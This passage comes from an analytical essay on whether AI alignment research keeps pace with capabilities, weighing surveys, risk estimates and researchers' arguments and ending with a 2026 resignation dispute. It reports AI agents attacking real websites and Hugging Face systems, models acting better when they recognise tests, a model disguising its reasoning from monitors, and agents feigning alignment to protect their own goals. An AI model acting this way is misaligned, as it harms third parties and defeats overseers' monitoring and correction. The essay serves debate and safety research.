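The number of failures can rise even as the failure rate falls. The rate fell about 31-fold, from 25.0% to 0.8%, so if people give the newer model 100 times as many tasks, it will produce about three times as many failures. More capable models can also do more damage each time they fail. This may be why Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in the same year that its models' test results improved.

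The companies' own procedures haven't clearly improved at the same pace. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights several lapses that Anthropic disclosed in August, including agents that ran without monitoring or restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources, and training in which grading put pressure on the models' written reasoning. Monitors often check this reasoning for signs of trouble, so a model that learns to make it look good is harder to monitor. Anthropic also disclosed that it took eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons.

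### When models can tell that it's a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it. METR (2026) raised this worry in its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's August report lists it among the limitations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

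A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. If a model behaves well in every one of n independent runs, its true failure rate is probably below

3 / n

With 1,000 runs, that limit is 0.3%. If the model recognises 900 of the runs as tests and behaves well in them for that reason, only the other 100 are informative about real use, and the limit rises to 3%. If it recognises all of them, the test provides no evidence about how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

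The summer's incidents suggest an opposite problem. Claude may have attacked real websites because it still believed they were part of a simulation. A model can give misleading results if it confuses tests with real situations, in either direction, and making tests more realistic helps only with a model that would otherwise recognize them as tests.

### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, grades developers instead of models. For its December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, it collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing, from public documents and a survey of the companies. A panel of independent experts then graded each company in every area. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C, while the other five companies got a D or D−. No company scored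 above a D for its plans to keep control of much more capable AI.

The grades are useful for comparing what companies disclose and promise, and the gap between the top three and the rest is hard to dismiss. They are much less useful for judging how well the models behave. The two companies with the best grades were the ones whose agents broke into other people's systems in 2026. A company that reports its failures honestly also gives the panel more to criticise, although one that publishes nothing loses marks for secrecy. Both the institute and many of the experts it asks are worried about advanced AI, so a panel with other views might well have given higher grades for the same evidence.

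## What researchers think, and the arguments for and against adequacy

Alignment researchers have often doubted that their field is succeeding. In 2024 the technology company AE Studio surveyed about 125 of them. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that they generally disagreed that alignment research was on track to solve alignment before AGI, or that current research covered the plausible approaches well. More than 60% supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. Most didn't expect AGI within five years, so their doubts didn't come only from expecting it soon.

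Respondents answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They had to decide for themselves what "solve alignment" meant, and Berg and colleagues quote the statement in one place without mentioning AGI, so it is less clear what people were rejecting. Respondents were more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be. This is compatible with the main result, because a field can make significant progress on a problem without solving it. Respondents also disagreed that advancing AI's capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals.

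### Who answers these surveys

AE Studio found nearly all its respondents through a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about advanced AI. Most were under 30, and about 60% had been in the field for less than two years. AE Studio works on neglected approaches to alignment and interpreted the results as a reason to pursue those approaches.

Self-selection can greatly distort a result like this. Suppose 500 people do alignment research and half of them doubt that the research is on track. If 40% of the doubters answer the survey but only 10% of the others do, 100 of the 125 respondents will be doubters, which is 80% of the sample compared with 50% of the field.

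Someone who was never worried about AI is unlikely to work on alignment, and someone who stops worrying may leave the field. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at two AI safety organisations, quit his job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. A later survey of working alignment researchers would not include his view that current methods will be enough.

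Surveys of AI researchers in general avoid some of this problem. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that the typical machine-learning researcher in a 2022 AI Impacts survey gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer was 10% when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. The answers evidently depended on the wording as much as on what the respondents knew.

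Grace and colleagues published a survey of thousands of AI researchers in 2024. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI was again 5–10%, depending on the wording, but the average was 15–20%, according to *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026). The average is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. These researchers understand machine learning, but many have never studied alignment, and the question was not about whether alignment research is adequate. Someone could put the risk at 5% and still consider the research badly inadequate, because 5% is an enormous risk of extinction.

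More recent polls by the research group CaML ask a panel of 15 researchers, and anyone else who wants to answer, directly about disputes within alignment. One panelist changing their mind moves the panel's result by almost seven percentage points. One reader objected that his answers could range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" depending on how he interpreted the questions.

The July 2026 letter asking for tools to slow AI development had more than 1,300 signatures from employees of leading AI companies by September, by Nolan's count. That is far more people than answered AE Studio's survey, and many of them know the newest models well. Unlike a survey, though, the letter doesn't show how many employees disagree.

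### The argument from supervision

The case for inadequacy doesn't depend on how many researchers believe it. It has four premises:

1. Present alignment methods work only when supervisors can judge what a model produces.
2. Models will come to produce things that people can't judge.
3. Nobody has shown that another method works on such models.
4. Developers may build them soon.

If all four are true, developers will probably build models that they don't know how to align.

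RLHF has the clearest need for supervisors because it rewards whatever people prefer. In *The Problem*, published in August 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that RLHF breaks down when people aren't clever enough to understand a model's proposals or their long-term consequences. OpenAI had already accepted this point in 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team and wrote that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence".

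In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, explains why alignment is hard. People can find a fault in a model, try a fix and check the result. This trial and error works only as long as they can read a record of what the model did and tell whether it was bad, because that judgment is their feedback.

People may still be able to supervise a model that outperforms them at a task, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion, and that Anthropic had just used Claude to turn an important proof into a form that a computer can verify. Mathematicians can check a proof they could never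 have found. But no program can check whether a company's ten-year strategy is honest or whether a proposed safeguard will work on a future model, and alignment depends heavily on judgements like these.

Hubinger thought in November 2025 that models were not yet too capable for people to supervise. Some records were so long that people needed a model's help to read them, but people could still understand everything in them. Jan Leike, who now works at Anthropic, similarly told Transformer that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman.

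MIRI expects models to pass human ability quickly once they approach it. It cites the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. This shows such a jump is possible, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can improve by playing itself millions of times. Language models have improved quickly but more steadily, and their abilities are uneven.

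### Could something replace human judgement?

Scalable oversight, one of several candidate methods, uses AI models to help people judge the work of stronger ones. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that the basic methods had worked better than he expected, but that researchers had put less effort into them than he had hoped. He also expects many things to start failing once models far exceed human ability.

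Hubinger is especially hopeful about interpretability. He argues that a more capable model can behave better during a test but isn't clearly better at keeping what it is hiding out of its thoughts. MIRI is much more doubtful. It thinks the same machinery makes a model both dangerous and useful, so there is no separate dangerous part to find. Training a model not to have alarming thoughts may also teach it to have them in a form that nobody can detect.

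Researchers can test these methods on model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a known fault. If a method finds the fault without prior information about it, that is good evidence that the method can detect faults of that kind, but weaker evidence that it can detect a fault that develops by itself in a more capable model.

OpenAI depends heavily on monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and this method may be getting less effective. In *AI 185 Preference Cascade* (September 2026), Mowshowitz judges that GPT-6 Astra behaves better in everyday use than another OpenAI model, Sol, but is harder to monitor, and that its greater ability doesn't fully explain the difference. He thinks Astra can disguise much of its reasoning when it expects people to disapprove. If he is right, Hubinger's observation from a year ago that misaligned models state their bad intentions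 openly is already less true.

Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope AI will do the missing research. The experiments with automated researchers give this hope some support, at least for problems where a score shows progress. Hubinger calls using AI this way a very good plan, but gives four reasons for people to work on the hard problems anyway. Research will probably still need a lot of human work when those problems arrive. The automated researcher has to be aligned too, which may require solving some of the same problems first. People who haven't worked on the problems won't know what to ask for or how to judge the results. And the automated research may take longer than a race allows.

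MIRI considers the plan to have AI do alignment research unsound because it thinks the work is too complex to entrust to an unaligned AI. The disagreement is over whether a model can be good enough to solve the hard problems while people can still check its work. Suppose people can supervise models up to an ability of 10 on some scale. If solving the problems takes an ability of 8, the plan could work, but if it takes 12, people would have to trust the model before they knew how to align it. Control methods, which make sabotage harder, could raise the limit somewhat, but nobody knows where the limit is or how much ability the problems require.

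### Learning from failures

In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (July 2023), Leike described the Superalignment team's goal as solving the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027. That date is months away and the team no longer exists, so OpenAI looks very unlikely to meet the goal. This suggests the research is taking longer than one of its leaders hoped, though it doesn't show when superintelligence will arrive.

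MIRI thinks the shortage of time is especially dangerous because many of the problems won't appear until a system is strong enough to do irreversible harm. Researchers would then have to solve them on the first try. MIRI compares testing weaker systems to giving power in a board game to a candidate for high office who knows you are watching. You couldn't tell from his behaviour what he would do with real power.

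Leike denies that everything has to work at once. "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models," he told Transformer. Garriga-Alonso argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, because no single new model will be so far ahead that it can take control. New models cost a lot to build, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress from one to the next has been smooth.

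How well this works depends on whether developers notice their failures. Suppose each generation of models has a 5% chance of a serious alignment failure. The chance of getting through ten generations without one is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If developers notice and fix four fifths of the failures before they do serious harm, the risk per generation falls to 1% and the chance of success rises to about 90%. But if models get better at hiding failures, developers will fix fewer of them, and the risk will rise with each generation.

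The incidents of 2026 partly support both sides. Developers found the problems, changed their procedures and suffered no disaster, which is what Leike's approach predicts. But they noticed some of the problems weeks or months late. The damage was a few compromised systems, but a similar delay would matter more with a model that could do permanent harm.

### Would an unsupervised model be dangerous?

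If the four premises are true, developers won't know whether a very capable model is aligned. The model could still be aligned, and Hubinger and MIRI disagree about how likely misalignment is.

Hubinger considers most current models "pretty well aligned". He worries about three ways later models might not be, and in early 2024 he estimated how likely each was to become a catastrophic problem.

- Pretraining alone could produce a misaligned model (5–10%).
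- Reinforcement learning could accidentally favour a misaligned persona, one of the many characters that a model can imitate (10–15%).
- Long training on real-world tasks could produce an agent with harmful goals of its own (20–25%).

He has since lowered the first estimate to 1–5% because much larger models still behave like text predictors rather than agents.

The misaligned personas seen so far have mostly been crude ones that resemble the evil AIs of fiction. Hubinger expects this to change as models become more capable. A weak model can only pretend to be a superintelligence, so training is unlikely to favour that persona. A stronger model can imitate a superintelligence well enough to score highly in training, and a misaligned superintelligent persona would be much better at hiding its misalignment.

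His largest estimate concerns training on tasks such as running a company for profit, which reward a model for acquiring money and influence and for continuing to operate. Enough of this training could produce an agent that pursues its own goals over long periods. If the agent pretended to be aligned to protect those goals, it would score well whatever they were, and training would not correct them. In November 2025 developers did little training of this kind, so the good behaviour of models at the time was weak evidence that such training would be safe.

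Hubinger doesn't combine his estimates. Taking the middle of each range and treating the three problems as independent, the chance that at least one becomes catastrophic was

1 − 0.925 × 0.875 × 0.775 ≈ 0.37

in 2024, and about 0.34 after his revision. The good news about pretraining makes little difference because he was never very worried about it.

MIRI thinks training almost never gives a powerful system the goals its developers intend. Its main analogy is evolution, which selected people for having descendants but gave them a taste for sugar and fat that modern food exploits. The analogy is a reason to expect some mismatch, but it only weakly supports near-certain extinction, because developers, unlike evolution, can inspect a model, change its training and try again.

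Garriga-Alonso thinks pretraining on human text has already given models a fairly natural understanding of human values. A commenter on Hubinger's Alignment Forum post, *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*, adds that researchers have evidence about the difficult parts of alignment, because today's models show that intelligence needn't look like ruthless optimisation. MIRI answers that a system can pass an ethics test without having the values it describes. A model that understands human values seems easier to train to act on them, but that understanding doesn't guarantee that it will.

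These disagreements lead to very different estimates of the danger:

| Who | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leadership | "upward of 90%" | Extinction, without an aggressive policy response soon |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Hubinger | over 10% | AI killing everyone within the next decade |
| David Dalrymple, of a British government research agency | 5–8% | Extinction caused by AI, with no further progress on alignment |
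| Greenblatt | 7% | Existential risk from misalignment, with international coordination and much more safety work |

The estimates aren't directly comparable, because they cover different outcomes, periods and conditions. Greenblatt's is low because he assumes a much greater effort than today's. Dalrymple's was 40–50% until January 2026, and he lowered it partly because current models were more aligned than he had expected.

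### Defences outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject an assumption behind the whole argument, that safety depends mainly on a model's goals. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that human power comes from using tools rather than from raw intelligence, and that "superintelligence" stops making sense once we separate what a system can do from the power it has. They argue that people can limit that power through auditing, monitoring, fail-safes and the rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the access it needs for its task. They would rather make society resilient to failures than try to stop AI from spreading, because they think restricting its spread would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

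*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so organisations and governments have many opportunities to intervene. On this view, AI could be acceptably safe even if alignment research is quite inadequate, because those interventions could limit the harm.

The hacking incidents at Anthropic are good evidence that these defences matter, because a properly isolated test would have prevented the harm whatever the model was trying to do. But the attack on Hugging Face counts against the view, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during testing, before any customer could use them. Better isolation might have stopped them, but development was already dangerous. Outside defences also need people to maintain them, and several of the 2026 incidents happened because developers had failed to do so.

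Stuart Russell, who wrote the most widely used AI textbook, thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. He said they would need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to the level people accept from nuclear reactors. So he agrees with much of what the optimists say about the technical problem but still considers the present effort inadequate.

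### What would change their minds

Hubinger has already changed his mind on one point in response to evidence, and experiments he has called for could change it on others. He wants researchers to build model organisms of long training on real-world tasks, mainly as a testing ground that gives them more time to study the hard problems. He adds that this work can produce evidence that those problems are real, but a fair experiment could also show that they aren't. If the models stayed aligned, or if existing methods reliably found and fixed their faults, his largest estimate should fall.

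MIRI would accept much less of the evidence that developers can produce now. It wants nobody to build superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and it thinks good behaviour in tests can't establish this. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose there is an even chance that a model is misaligned, that an aligned model always passes a test, and that a misaligned one passes with probability q. After a pass, the chance that the model is misaligned is

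q / (1 + q)

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being misaligned before a safety test, and aligned models always pass. If misaligned models hide it poorly and pass 20% of the time, a pass lowers that chance to 17%, so the test is quite informative. If they hide it well and pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 49%, so passing is almost no evidence of alignment.

This is a sound reason not to rely on tests alone, but it also makes MIRI's position hard to refute, because good behaviour hardly counts against it even though bad behaviour supports it. Progress in interpretability should be stronger evidence against it than good behaviour is, since a method that reliably exposed hidden goals in model organisms wouldn't depend on how well a model behaved.

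Leike's approach would look much worse if a new model were suddenly far more capable than the last, or if developers discovered a dangerous fault that had gone unnoticed through several generations of models. Steady progress and quickly repaired failures would support it. The strongest evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be an AI system gaining serious power despite well-maintained defences. The Hugging Face attack doesn't quite fit that description, because OpenAI's monitoring had large gaps.

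### The dispute over Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't fully grasped the stakes. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were caught in a race, which they justified by believing that no rival would be as responsible. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his shares would have vested, which is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right.

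Coxon's colleague Hubinger, by then Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was doing what it could but didn't yet have a plan "to solve alignment for superintelligence" and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, replied in a personal capacity that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

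Hubinger is very well placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan, so his statement is strong evidence that it had none in September. His 10% estimate is a personal judgement and deserves less weight. It also covers a longer period than Coxon's claim that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger had already published most of the reasoning behind his worry ten months earlier.

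A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026). *'We may not survive this'* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that he too resigned within days. Benton had managed Anthropic's team for scalable oversight, the research most directly concerned with supervising stronger models. He called for more transparency and independent safeguards (The New Indian Express, *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence*, 2026).

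Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's similar post when he left OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg points out that this doesn't make Coxon more credible. People may find a warning more plausible just because they keep seeing it, whether it is true or false. The public was also already angry about data centres.

Some critics were unimpressed by the warning or by the people giving it. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away. That prediction was wrong, which is a reason to distrust insiders' confident timelines, but it is weak evidence about whether a plan for superintelligence exists.

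According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Days later, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that prevention can keep up. He cited the Hugging Face attack and the prospect of AI that improves itself. Smith reports that the heads of OpenAI and xAI quickly agreed with him.

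It is striking that the companies accused of racing concede that safety work is too slow for the present pace of development, but their concession doesn't settle who should set a slower pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A slowdown that kept every company in its present position would benefit the leader.

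Amodei published a second essay on the subject later in the year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei offers little argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Competent work would have prevented several of the 2026 incidents, but Hubinger worries about problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.
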